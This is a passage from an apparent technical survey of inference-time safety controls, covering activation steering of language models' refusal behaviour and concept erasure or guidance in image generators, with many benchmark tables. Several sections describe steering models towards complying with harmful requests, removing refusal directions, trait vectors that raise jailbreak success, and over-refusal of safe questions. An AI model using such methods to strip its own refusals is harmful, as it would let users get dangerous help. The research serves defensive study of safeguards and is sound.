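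A two-dimensional example shows how much the penalty can shrink if we ignore the condition on length. Suppose the penalty is 9 times the squared change along the first axis plus the squared change along the second, and *d* points exactly between the axes. Moving one unit straight along *d* is a change of (0.71, 0.71), with a penalty of 5. The change (0.14, 1.27) goes just as far along *d*, but its penalty is only 1.8. This step is longer, but most of it is along the second axis, where change is penalized less.

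On Qwen2.5-14B, the researchers measured collateral damage and accuracy at many strengths, using both COAST and plain vector addition. On each of six benchmarks, the correlation between damage and accuracy was stronger than −0.9. The measure is therefore a useful warning sign, but this doesn't show that the weights in *Σ* are right. Both damage and accuracy loss tend to grow as steering strength increases, so the unweighted distance between *x* and *h* might correlate just as well.

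Nguyen and colleagues tested steering by pushing models towards complying with harmful requests, the opposite of a safety knob's purpose. At the same success rate, COAST kept accuracy up to 20% higher than plain addition did. It also raised the success rate by up to 30% over Angular Steering, which rotates activations within a fixed plane. COAST slowed the models by at most 4%.

The closest rival is Slerp, which rotates the activation straight towards *d* without changing its length. Slerp is what COAST becomes when every direction costs the same, so comparing the two isolates the benefit of the weights. These are averages over all strengths:

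| Model | Success, Slerp | Success, COAST | Accuracy, Slerp | Accuracy, COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7% | 52.1% | 66.0% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7% | 54.8% | 60.1% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6% | 6.9% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3% | 19.5% | 71.9% | 72.2% |

The differences are tiny, though averaging over strengths could hide a larger gain at some settings. Most of COAST's advantage over plain addition probably comes from preserving the activation's length, which Slerp also does.

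*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) improves the vector differently, by removing "sharp" directions, along which a tiny change can make the model's behaviour swing erratically. These directions account for only 1% to 5% of a typical steering vector's squared length, but steering along them alone reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested. Removing them leaves the vector nearly identical and makes the model's response less abrupt, by a median factor of 4. This should make steering more predictable, though a smoother response doesn't guarantee better answers to unrelated questions.

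### Keeping activations in their normal range

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combine three simple guards against broken text. The first, norm preservation, rescales the steered activation to its original length:

$$h'' = h'\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h' \rVert}$$

For example, if *h* has length 10 and steering adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the sum has length 14.1. Rescaling brings the length back to 10, so the activation turns by 45 degrees but its length doesn't change.

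The second guard, clamping, limits how far the activation can go along the steering direction. With *v* scaled to length one, the program computes the projection *s* = *h*″ · *v*, finds the nearest value *ŝ* in a permitted range, and adds (*ŝ* − *s*)*v* to the activation. Eshraghi and colleagues used a range of 0 to 40, so a projection of 55 would become 40. The third guard lowers the output probability of tokens the model has already used.

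When Gemma 2 2B was steered away from toxic text, the three guards together reduced perplexity from about 82 to 30 and cut repeated phrases to about a third. The guards weren't tested separately, so some of the improvement may come from the repetition penalty alone.

They also asked whether every token needs steering. Their method flips a biased coin at each token and adds the vector only with probability *p*. On Llama 3.1 8B, *p* = 0.5 kept over 95% of the reduction in toxicity. The results for Gemma 2 2B include a second task, making neutral text sound fearful:

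| Probability *p* | Reduction in toxicity score | Increase in fear score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Steering half the tokens achieved 90% of the toxicity reduction seen at *p* = 0.9, but less than half of the increase in fear. Perplexity and repetition rose with *p*, so steering more than half the tokens lowers text quality while reducing toxicity only slightly further.

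It is less clear that randomness helps. Eshraghi and colleagues kept the strength fixed while lowering *p*, which also lowers the total amount of steering. Steering every token at half the strength might work as well, but they don't compare the two directly. They found that the best strength rises as *p* falls, which suggests *p* and strength can partly replace each other.

Another option is to steer only the start of the answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes a method that applies full strength to the first few positions and none afterwards, as well as schedules in which the strength decreases gradually.

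### Fluent text with missing knowledge

Many steering studies use multiple-choice questions, which can't show whether the model still writes well. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues tested free-form answers from Llama 3.3 70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (April 2026). They told the model in its system prompt to be dishonest, or to be dismissive towards people in distress, and used steering to counteract the instruction.

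They compared three rules. Fixed steering adds the same vector to every token. The other two act only on tokens whose projection onto the steering direction is below a threshold, which makes them a simple kind of gate. Target steering moves each such token to a set value, and mirror steering moves it further the further it lies below the threshold. A language model scored honesty, compassion and coherence from 0 to 100:

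| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | MMLU | Compassion | Coherence | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good instructions, no steering | 93 | 95 | 82% | 81 | 94 | 82% |
| Bad instructions, no steering | 24 | 94 | – | 25 | 88 | – |
| Fixed steering | 75 | 89 | 69% | 78 | 87 | 75% |
| Target steering | 77 | 87 | 66% | 75 | 91 | 78% |
| Mirror steering | 62 | 89 | 79% | 71 | 95 | 82% |

The coherence scores are similar partly because Herbster and colleagues chose settings that kept at least 90% of the original coherence. The scores also don't capture a large loss in accuracy. Target steering towards honesty lowered coherence by 8 points and MMLU accuracy by 16.

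Mirror steering preserved the most knowledge but restored less honesty and compassion, so these single points don't show that it has the better trade-off curve. The ranking also changed with the model. On Qwen3.6-27B, fixed steering scored 80 on honesty, compared with 66 for target steering and 54 for mirror steering, and all three scored 92 or 93 on coherence.

The results above come from steering both the prompt and the answer. When Herbster and colleagues used the fixed rule to steer only the answer, honesty on Llama fell from 75 to 38, while coherence rose only from 89 to 91. Some damage also takes time to appear. Over a ten-turn conversation with fixed steering towards compassion, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply grew from about 4% to 18%, whereas it stayed stable with mirror steering.

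### Setting the strength by a budget

An operator could decide in advance how much accuracy to give up and then choose the strongest effect within that limit. Raj tried this with mean-difference vectors on four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering each of seven behaviours up and down, which makes 56 cases. The limit applied to each of three benchmarks, including MMLU. Raj then froze the settings and tested them on new questions:

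| Allowed loss of accuracy | Cases with any steering | Still effective and within the limit on new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (77%) |

With a 1-point limit, the best choice in most cases was not to steer. Raj required statistical confidence that the loss was within the limit, so some of the failures may be due to too few questions rather than real damage. The effect on behaviour was much more stable, averaging about 12 percentage points both on the data used to choose the settings and on new data.

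A budget protects only the abilities that its benchmarks measure. None of the three protected benchmarks tests mathematics separately, and at the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 GSM8K questions, however, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. Perplexity on ordinary text rose by 6.6% on average, and more where the steering was stronger relative to the model's usual activations.

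The chosen strengths didn't always work outside multiple-choice questions either. A language model rated how strongly each free-form answer refused, on a scale from 0 to 4. The unsteered models averaged 2.62. Steering away from refusal lowered the average to 2.25, but steering towards refusal also lowered it, to 2.51.

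## Steering only when it is needed

A constant steering vector shifts the activations for every prompt, even though nearly all prompts in most services are harmless. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaSteer* that adding a refusal vector to Gemma 2 9B stopped over 99% of the attacks they tried. But the model then answered only 6% of XSTest's safe questions, down from 82%, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 79% to zero.

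A gate avoids most of this cost by steering only when the input looks harmful. It multiplies the strength *a* by a number *g*(*h*) between 0 and 1, which depends on the current activation:

$$h' = h + a\,g(h)\,v$$

The loss of quality then depends on the gate's errors. In the Gemma example, the constant vector lost 76 of every 100 safe questions. A gate that wrongly opened on 2% of them would reduce that loss to one or two. But a harmful prompt that the gate misses gets no steering, however high *a* is. As with a filter's threshold, reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

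### A yes-or-no condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a hard gate called CAST. They record activations for 4,050 harmful prompts and as many harmless ones, and take the direction *c* along which these vary most. The gate compares each new activation with *c*:

$$g(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \dfrac{|h \cdot c|}{\lVert h \rVert\,\lVert c \rVert} > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

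In practice, the method also applies a squashing function before the comparison. The threshold *θ* is a second safety knob. An automatic search picks *θ*, the layer to examine, and whether to steer above or below the threshold. For Hermes 2 Pro, the result was to steer when the similarity was below 0.048.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
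| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

The harmless test prompts behind these excellent-looking results came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless examples for building the gate. When Sheng and colleagues ran CAST on three newer models, all three scored 0% on GSM8K and on a harder mathematics test. In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found a similar result on Llama 3.1 8B, whose GSM8K accuracy fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. They plotted the gate's scores and found many mathematics questions on the harmful side of the threshold.

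Each group was testing a competitor to its own method, but their results agree. In Sheng and colleagues' test, Llama answered 90.0% of XSTest's safe questions with CAST and 92.4% without it, so an over-refusal test alone would not have revealed the failure. Including mathematics among the harmless examples might have prevented it.

### A map that ignores harmless activations

AlphaSteer has no threshold. It computes the steering vector from the activation itself, using a matrix *Δ*:

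$$h' = h + a\,\Delta h$$

The matrix has to give zero for harmless activations and the refusal vector *r* for harmful ones. Suppose that each activation has two numbers, that harmless prompts always lie on the first axis, at (*x*, 0), and that harmful ones lie at (*x*, 2). Let *r* be (−2, 1). Then the matrix

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

ignores the first number. It turns a harmless (3, 0) into (0, 0), so that prompt stays where it was at any strength. It turns a harmful (3, 2) into (−2, 1), which is exactly *r*, and the activation moves to (1, 3).

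Suppose that a harmless question with alarming wording lies at (3, 0.5). It receives a quarter of the refusal vector, or all of it at *a* = 4. If the developer added this question to the harmless examples, they would span both axes. The only matrix that gives zero for all of them would then be the zero matrix, so harmful prompts would get no steering either. The method also can't act on a harmful prompt at (9, 0), even if all harmless prompts had *x* below 5, so that a simple threshold could separate them.

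In a real model, the directions on which harmless activations have no component form the "null space". Sheng and colleagues compute a matrix *P* that keeps only the part of an activation in that space. They set *Δ* = *MP* and choose *M* to minimise

$$\lVert M P H_m - R \rVert^2 + \beta\,\lVert M P \rVert^2$$

where the columns of *H_m* are harmful activations, every column of *R* is *r*, and *β* discourages large entries. A formula gives the best *M* directly. Because real harmless activations usually have at least a small component in every direction, they treat a chosen percentage of the weakest directions as empty. Raising this percentage leaves more room for steering but lets more of it reach harmless prompts.

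They tested seven kinds of attack on 100 harmful questions:

| Model and method | Attacks that succeeded | Safe XSTest questions not answered | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52% | 8% | 81% |
| Constant refusal vector | 0% | 96% | 65% |
| CAST | 19% | 10% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 8% | 9% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% | 3% | 96% |
| Constant refusal vector | 0% | 28% | 1% |
| CAST | 33% | 6% | 0% |
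| AlphaSteer | 3% | 4% | 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 75% | 18% | 79% |
| Constant refusal vector | 1% | 94% | 0% |
| CAST | 27% | 24% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 2% | 21% | 79% |

AlphaSteer kept nearly all of the constant vector's protection with almost no measured loss of quality. Scores on harmless tasks also stayed level as the researchers raised the steering strength, which is better evidence than a result at a single setting. The map still misses some attacks. On Llama, an attack called Cipher, which disguises requests as coded text, succeeded 37% of the time, although the constant vector stopped it completely.

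### A strength for every token

Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), the method that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues built around source, target and control examples, gives each token its own strength. At every steered layer, a small classifier estimates the probability that the token's activation comes from unwanted text:

$$g(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

The weights *w* and the offset *b* come from training. If *w* · *h* + *b* is −3, the token gets 5% of the full steering; at 0 it gets 50%, and at 3 it gets 95%. The researchers trained the classifiers on 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. With so few examples and thousands of numbers per activation, a classifier could separate the two sets using features that differ only by chance, so the researchers first compressed each activation to five numbers.

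They compared methods on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. For each method, they chose the least toxic setting that raised perplexity by at most 5% and lowered accuracy on MMLU, the test of academic knowledge, by at most 3%:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: toxicity | Qwen2.5 7B: MMLU | Gemma 2 2B: toxicity | Gemma 2 2B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 29.4% | 74.2% | 18.5% | 53.1% |
| Constant vector | 14.2% | 73.1% | 4.5% | 51.8% |
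| Same vector with DSAS | 9.8% | 73.0% | 3.5% | 51.8% |
| CAST | 11.1% | 74.3% | 14.1% | 53.1% |
| AlphaSteer | 16.3% | 72.7% | 6.9% | 52.9% |

The gate helped clearly on Qwen and slightly on Gemma, though this comparison includes no over-refusal figure. CAST preserved MMLU scores here, so a hard gate does not necessarily harm performance on academic questions. AlphaSteer did worse than the constant vector on both models, perhaps because it must learn a matrix with millions of entries. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues note that this makes it prone to overfitting when data are scarce.

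DSAS also fails less severely than a hard gate. A classifier that learned nothing and always gave 0.5 would simply apply a constant vector at half strength. The same gate works in an image generator. Researchers used it to steer pictures of bananas and five other subjects towards blurriness. Other pictures stayed mostly sharp, but in the banana pictures the blur usually spread over the whole picture instead of just the banana.

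Gating can also apply to individual numbers within an activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) steers a number only if its values reliably differ between toxic and non-toxic text, and only while its current value is more typical of toxic text. On Gemma 3 4B, toxic continuations fell from 6.5% without steering to 3.5% with DSAS and 0.5% with DSAS and GAPS together, within the same limit on lost ability. Checking the current value produced most of the gain.

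### Steering towards an alternative

These gates control when to steer, but a refusal vector still tends to produce a curt refusal. Kwon and colleagues' ALTSTEER, published in August 2026, adds a second vector that steers the model to explain the refusal and suggest a safe alternative. Someone who asks how to pick a neighbour's lock might get an explanation of the refusal and advice on finding a locksmith for their own door.

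To make this vector, the researchers had the model refuse the same harmful requests in two ways, once with a reason and an alternative and once in a single bare sentence. They averaged the difference in activations and removed the part that lay along the refusal vector. At token *i* of an answer of up to *T* = 512 tokens, the two strengths are

$$a_{\text{refuse}} = a_1\left(1 - \sqrt{i/T}\right), \qquad a_{\text{alternative}} = a_2\left(1 + \sqrt{i/T}\right)$$

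On Llama 3.1 8B, with *a*₁ = 1.5 and *a*₂ = 1, the two steering strengths are 1.5 and 1 at the start of the answer. By token 128, they are 0.75 and 1.5.

To measure usefulness, GPT-4o checked whether each reply to a harmful request refused, whether it offered an alternative, and whether that alternative was itself unsafe:

| Model | Replies with an alternative | Unsafe share of those | Replies with a safe alternative |
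|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 8.6% | 22.4% |
| With ALTSTEER | 74.6% | 18.0% | 61.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.8% | 6.1% | 84.3% |
| With ALTSTEER | 90.3% | 8.0% | 83.1% |

Llama offered far more safe alternatives, while Qwen, which already offered them, did not improve. But the share of Llama's replies with an unsafe alternative also rose, from 2% to 13% (the product of the first two columns). The total unsafe rate may have risen by less, because these figures leave out harmful replies that offered no alternative. Using the alternative vector alone was worse, with 25% of alternatives unsafe. The scores also count whether a reply contains an alternative, which is a much weaker test than asking users whether it helped them.

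ALTSTEER's gate opens when the activation's cosine similarity with the refusal vector, averaged across all layers, is above zero, which indicates that the model is already leaning towards refusal. The method barely reduced performance on harmless tasks. Llama's GSM8K accuracy went from 74.6% to 74.3%, and it answered 93.6% of XSTest's safe questions with or without steering. But the gate is likely to miss harmful prompts that the model is about to answer. Llama's refusal rate on the four harmful test sets stayed the same or fell by about one percentage point, so the method changes how the model refuses more than how often. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) uses a similar signal, but steers more strongly the further an activation already lies along the refusal direction.

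### Harmless vectors that weaken refusal

Adding a steering vector for an unrelated purpose, such as changing a model's personality, can also make the model comply with harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested such vectors on six models. Steering Qwen2.5 14B towards self-awareness raised its unsafe rate on plain harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%. Other vectors made models safer. Across all the tests, the change in attack success ranged from a rise of 57 percentage points to a fall of 50.

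The cosine similarity between a trait's vector and the refusal direction predicts the trait's effect well, but the trait's meaning does not. If a vector of length 10 has a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the refusal direction, adding it also subtracts 2 units of refusal. In a test with one simple attack, this similarity correlated with the change in attack success at −0.92 to −0.95 on five of the six models. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship.

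The obvious repair is to remove the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that this recovers only some of the lost safety. Their method, from August 2026, learns which direction to remove. (They also call it CAST, but it is unrelated to Lee and colleagues' gate.) For a unit vector *u*, the repaired vector is

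$$v^{*} = v - (u \cdot v)\,u$$

rescaled to the length of *v*. Training looks for the *u* that best preserves the probability of refusal words such as "cannot" on harmful prompts. It does so under two constraints: the vector's intended effect may change only slightly, and refusal words may not become more likely on harmless prompts.

They tested vectors for three traits (corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness) against plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack. The average unsafe rates were:

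| Vector | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repair also worked against three kinds of attack that were not in the training data. The vectors achieved 105%, 88% and 113% of their intended effect on the three models, in the order of the table. The steered models refused at most 3.2 percentage points more of XSTest's safe questions than the unsteered models did.

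In one test on Llama, dropping both constraints raised false refusals by 50 points. Removing two, four or eight directions instead of one did not improve the overall trade-off in the single case tested. The evidence covers mainly three traits that the researchers chose for being easy to steer.

### How many directions control refusal

If refusal depends on a single direction, one number may be enough to control it. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues tested how many directions are needed to both cause refusals when added and prevent them when removed, using Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B.

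For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and using up to five added little. Several different directions worked about equally well. But when an instruction told the model to refuse everything, even harmless questions, removing five directions left Llama's refusals largely in place and made much of Qwen's text incoherent. The directions came from three standard extraction methods, so another method might still find a small set that works.

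*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks beyond the model's abilities. On Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. *Controlling Refusal Behavior of LLMs via Stiefel-Constrained Rotation Steering* (2026) notes that unrelated directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions have cosine similarities near 0, so these values are high. The component the directions share may explain why they have such similar effects.

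Steering along any of the 11 directions made the model refuse more prompts, both harmful and harmless, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. The choice of direction mostly changed how the refusals were worded, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for missing details. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise found that a direction for refusing out of ignorance and one for refusing on safety grounds both increased refusals, but the model gave different reasons for them.

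A one-number knob can therefore control how readily a model refuses for safety reasons, but choosing a different refusal direction probably won't reduce over-refusal much. Reducing it takes information about the prompt, which a gate provides. The knob also gives poor control over refusals made for other reasons. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, unanswerable or beyond their abilities.

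## Direct comparisons between the methods

Most papers compare a new method mainly with others of the same family. A few compare methods from several families on the same model and tests, but they rarely tune every method with equal care, and a badly chosen setting can make a good method look poor.

### Guidance and erasure on Stable Diffusion

*Decoupled Safety Control* compares ESD and RECE, which change the model's weights, with Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE, which don't. SAFREE, by Jaehong Yoon and colleagues, treats a list of unsafe terms as directions in the text encoder's space and removes the parts of the prompt's embeddings that lie along them.

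The paper's own method is a controller that runs on top of either safeguard. Safe Latent Diffusion uses one unsafe prompt both to decide where a picture needs correcting and to compute the correction, so it can also remove harmless features. At each denoising step, the controller compares a proposed correction *v* with a direction *h* that represents what the user legitimately asked for. It then applies *v* in full, removes some of its overlap with *h*, or adds nothing and leaves the step to the original safeguard. When it removes overlap, the correction becomes

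$$v - \gamma\,\frac{\langle v, h \rangle}{\lVert h \rVert^2}\,h$$

where *γ* grows from 0 to 1 with the overlap. If *h* is (1, 0) and *v* is (0.28, 0.96), *γ* is 0.5 and the correction becomes (0.14, 0.96). The added correction fades out over roughly the last quarter of the run.

The unsafe rates below are for three collections of attack prompts for nudity, with 79, 116 and 1,000 prompts. FID and CLIP scores are for 10,000 ordinary COCO captions:

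| Method on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 79.7% | 80.9% | 96.2% | 25.04 | 31.38 |
| ESD | 45.6% | 42.2% | 62.8% | 27.38 | 30.59 |
| RECE | 17.7% | 28.4% | 65.1% | 33.94 | 30.29 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 48.1% | 62.9% | 88.1% | 36.47 | 29.28 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion with controller | 8.9% | 6.0% | 16.9% | 32.68 | 28.65 |
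| SAFREE | 27.8% | 35.3% | 60.1% | 25.29 | 30.98 |
| SAFREE with controller | 2.5% | 13.7% | 16.7% | 20.95 | 30.36 |

SAFREE beats ESD on all five measures without changing any weights. RECE is safer than SAFREE on two of the three collections, but its FID is almost nine points worse. Safe Latent Diffusion is the least safe of the four established methods and has the worst FID. Its FID is 46% higher than the base model's, compared with a 30% rise at the strongest setting in its original paper. These rankings hold only for the settings tested, because each method ran at only one point on its trade-off curve. The established methods used their published settings, and the controller's settings came from a separate calibration set.

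SAFREE with the controller has an FID of 20.95, which is better than the base model's 25.04 but isn't evidence of higher quality. The reference pictures are not the base model's own output, since the base model would then score zero. A perfect safeguard would leave ordinary pictures unchanged and score 25.04. The lower score means that the ordinary pictures changed and their overall statistics moved closer to those of the reference set. FID ignores the captions, and the CLIP score fell from 31.38 to 30.36, so the pictures probably match their captions slightly less well. SAFREE with the controller also has a worse CLIP score than ESD, although its FID is more than six points better.

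FID also depends on the number of pictures. The same combination scores 17.14 with all 30,000 captions instead of the first 10,000. That drop of 3.8 points is nearly as large as the combination's lead over the base model, so only scores from equal numbers of pictures are comparable.

The gain in safety is much better established. Five raters who didn't know which method had made each image labelled the images for all 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts. They judged 13.1% unsafe for SAFREE with the controller and 47.9% for SAFREE with Safety-Guided Flow, the early-guidance method described above. The controller added only 3% to SAFREE's generation time. But its safety benefit was smaller on a test of seven broader categories, such as hate and self-harm. The controller cut SAFREE's average unsafe rate on that test from 15.3% to 8.8% according to the original classifier, but only from 13.0% to 10.7%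 according to human raters.

### Erasure and guidance on autoregressive image models

Some newer image generators work like language models, predicting a picture as a grid of tokens, one at a time, usually starting from the top left. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) compared erasure with inference-time methods on three such models.

Their erasure method applies ESD's training target to next-token scores instead of noise predictions, and *η* again sets the suppression strength. A frozen copy of the model generates a picture of the unwanted concept. For each token of this picture, the copy makes one prediction with the concept as the prompt and one with an empty prompt. The edited model is trained to match the probabilities computed from the target. Both predictions start from the same half-finished picture. If each prediction used its own picture, the two pictures would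 soon differ in many ways unrelated to the concept, and training would damage the model before it removed the concept.

The rivals included a negative prompt, an adapted version of Safe Latent Diffusion, ordinary fine-tuning and EAR, an earlier erasure method. The adapted version has no warm-up, because the first steps of an autoregressive model draw the top of the picture, which a warm-up would leave unprotected. The table shows how often a detector found nudity on two sets of risky prompts:

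| Model and method | T2I-RiskyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 45.8% | 91.6% | 14.2 |
| Negative prompt | 17.7% | 35.8% | 16.2 |
| Adapted Safe Latent Diffusion | 25.2% | 59.0% | 15.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 27.3% | 45.3% | 14.6 |
| Obliviate | 3.7% | 3.2% | 15.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 62.1% | 55.8% | 12.4 |
| Negative prompt | 18.5% | 19.0% | 13.7 |
| Adapted Safe Latent Diffusion | 50.4% | 22.1% | 18.3 |
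| Ordinary fine-tuning | 45.7% | 51.0% | 11.9 |
| EAR | 28.3% | 11.6% | 31.6 |
| Obliviate | 18.1% | 1.1% | 12.3 |

Obliviate removed more nudity than a negative prompt and had a better FID on all three models, including Emu3-Gen, although the two methods were nearly tied on one set of prompts for Janus-Pro. Not every erasure method beats a negative prompt on both measures, as EAR's FID of 31.6 shows.

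How well erasure works depends on the concept as much as the method. Obliviate reduced Coca-Cola branding from at least 88% of pictures to 5% or less on all three models, but gore still appeared in 39% of Liquid's pictures and 78% of Janus-Pro's. Erasing several concepts together was also harder than erasing one. Shakibania and colleagues merged separate edits to Janus-Pro, each for a different kind of object. The detector found none of the erased objects after one or two edits, but found them in 48% of cases after five.

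The researchers tuned the methods unevenly. They tried over 100 settings for the adapted Safe Latent Diffusion, but used EAR's released weights for nudity. They chose Obliviate's learning rate, training length and strength separately for each model and concept. They published results at a range of strengths only for Obliviate, so the other methods again have one data point each.

In that sweep, raising *η* from 1 to 2 on Emu3-Gen cut nudity on Ring-A-Bell from 11.6% to 5.3% but worsened FID from 15.3 to 25.6. The CLIP score rose from 13.41 to 13.60 and was above the original model's 13.32 at both settings, so CLIP score alone would have suggested an improvement. On Liquid, FID rose only from 14.7 to 16.5 as *η* went from 1 to 4. The training loss also affected image quality. When Liquid was trained on single target tokens instead of whole distributions, its FID was 23.2 instead of 15.4, and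 erasure was slightly weaker on three of the four prompt sets.

### Models that need only a few steps

*Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* compares weight edits with guidance on two flow models, FLUX.1-lite and MeanFlow. FLUX.1-lite takes eight steps in these tests. MeanFlow has the same architecture but takes four, because its developers trained it to imitate FLUX.1-lite using larger steps.

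The paper's own method, VESFlow, uses a classifier *g* that estimates how likely the finished picture is to be unsafe. At time *t*, it changes the model's predicted velocity by

$$\Delta v = \lambda\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,\frac{\nabla g}{1-g}$$

where *λ* is the suppression strength. Apart from the time factor, this is the ideal correction behind Dynamic Negative Guidance, with a classifier supplying the probability. A gate skips the correction unless the prompt's CLIP embedding is close to one of a list of unsafe terms.

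The unsafe rates below are for 400 MMA-Diffusion prompts, and FID is for 1,000 COCO captions. LPIPS measures how different an ordinary picture looks from the base model's version, with 0 meaning identical:

| Method | FLUX.1-lite: unsafe rate | FLUX.1-lite: FID | FLUX.1-lite: LPIPS | MeanFlow: unsafe rate | MeanFlow: FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 66.5% | 62.3 | 0 | 41.7% | 60.0 |
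| EraseAnything (weights) | 66.0% | 61.4 | 0.076 | 25.0% | 61.4 |
| UCE (weights) | 55.7% | 60.8 | 0.193 | 34.8% | 59.5 |
| ESD (weights) | 37.0% | 59.0 | 0.535 | 28.7% | 69.0 |
| DVE (guidance) | 18.5% | 61.2 | 0.279 | 33.1% | 64.3 |
| Safety-Guided Flow (guidance) | 63.2% | 62.2 | 0.341 | 33.0% | 60.5 |
| VESFlow (guidance) | 5.2% | 62.1 | 0.002 | 7.5% | 60.0 |

On FLUX.1-lite, ESD had the best FID, better even than the base model's, yet it changed ordinary pictures more than any other method. This is direct evidence for the limit of FID described above. VESFlow barely changed ordinary pictures, mainly because its gate skips most ordinary prompts. Without the gate, FID rose to 63.6 at the chosen strength and to 67.5 at three times that strength. On Ring-A-Bell, the gate didn't reduce safety at the chosen threshold.

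The EraseAnything results show that a setting can transfer poorly between models. The researchers used EraseAnything's published recipe for a larger FLUX model to train a small set of added weights on FLUX.1-lite. Those weights severely degraded FLUX.1-lite's pictures, and scaling the weights down didn't restore the quality. But the same weights worked on MeanFlow, cutting the unsafe rate from 41.7% to 25.0% with little change in FID. For FLUX.1-lite, the researchers switched to a gentler recipe, which preserved quality but removed almost no unsafe content.

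SAFREE also lost much of its effect here. On FLUX.1-lite, it left the unsafe rate at 66.2% and lowered the CLIP score from 0.260 to 0.245. *Safe Few-Step Generation via Velocity Editing* attributes the weaker effect to the text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses CLIP, which places nudity-related prompts close together, while FLUX uses T5, which spreads the same meaning over many directions. SAFREE's good result on the older model is therefore weak evidence that it will work on newer ones.

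VESFlow's lead partly reflects how the methods were tuned. The researchers tried several strengths and time windows for the guidance methods but mostly used official settings for the weight-editing methods. When removing a concept would have damaged quality, they reported a milder setting that preserved quality, so some rivals' high unsafe rates reflect that choice. VESFlow also didn't lead on violence, where its unsafe rate on FLUX.1-lite was 42.8%, compared with 35.2% for ESD and 17.6% for DVE. DVE got its low rate partly by producing images that didn't match the prompt, such as an unrelated outdoor scene for a prompt about a man with a gun on the subway.

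### Prompting, fine-tuning and steering in language models

The largest comparisons for language models test how well each method adds a concept rather than suppresses one. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) had Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters answer ten ordinary instructions for each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and an answer with a zero on any rating scores zero.

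| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (small trained change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA (small set of added weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mean-difference steering vector | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

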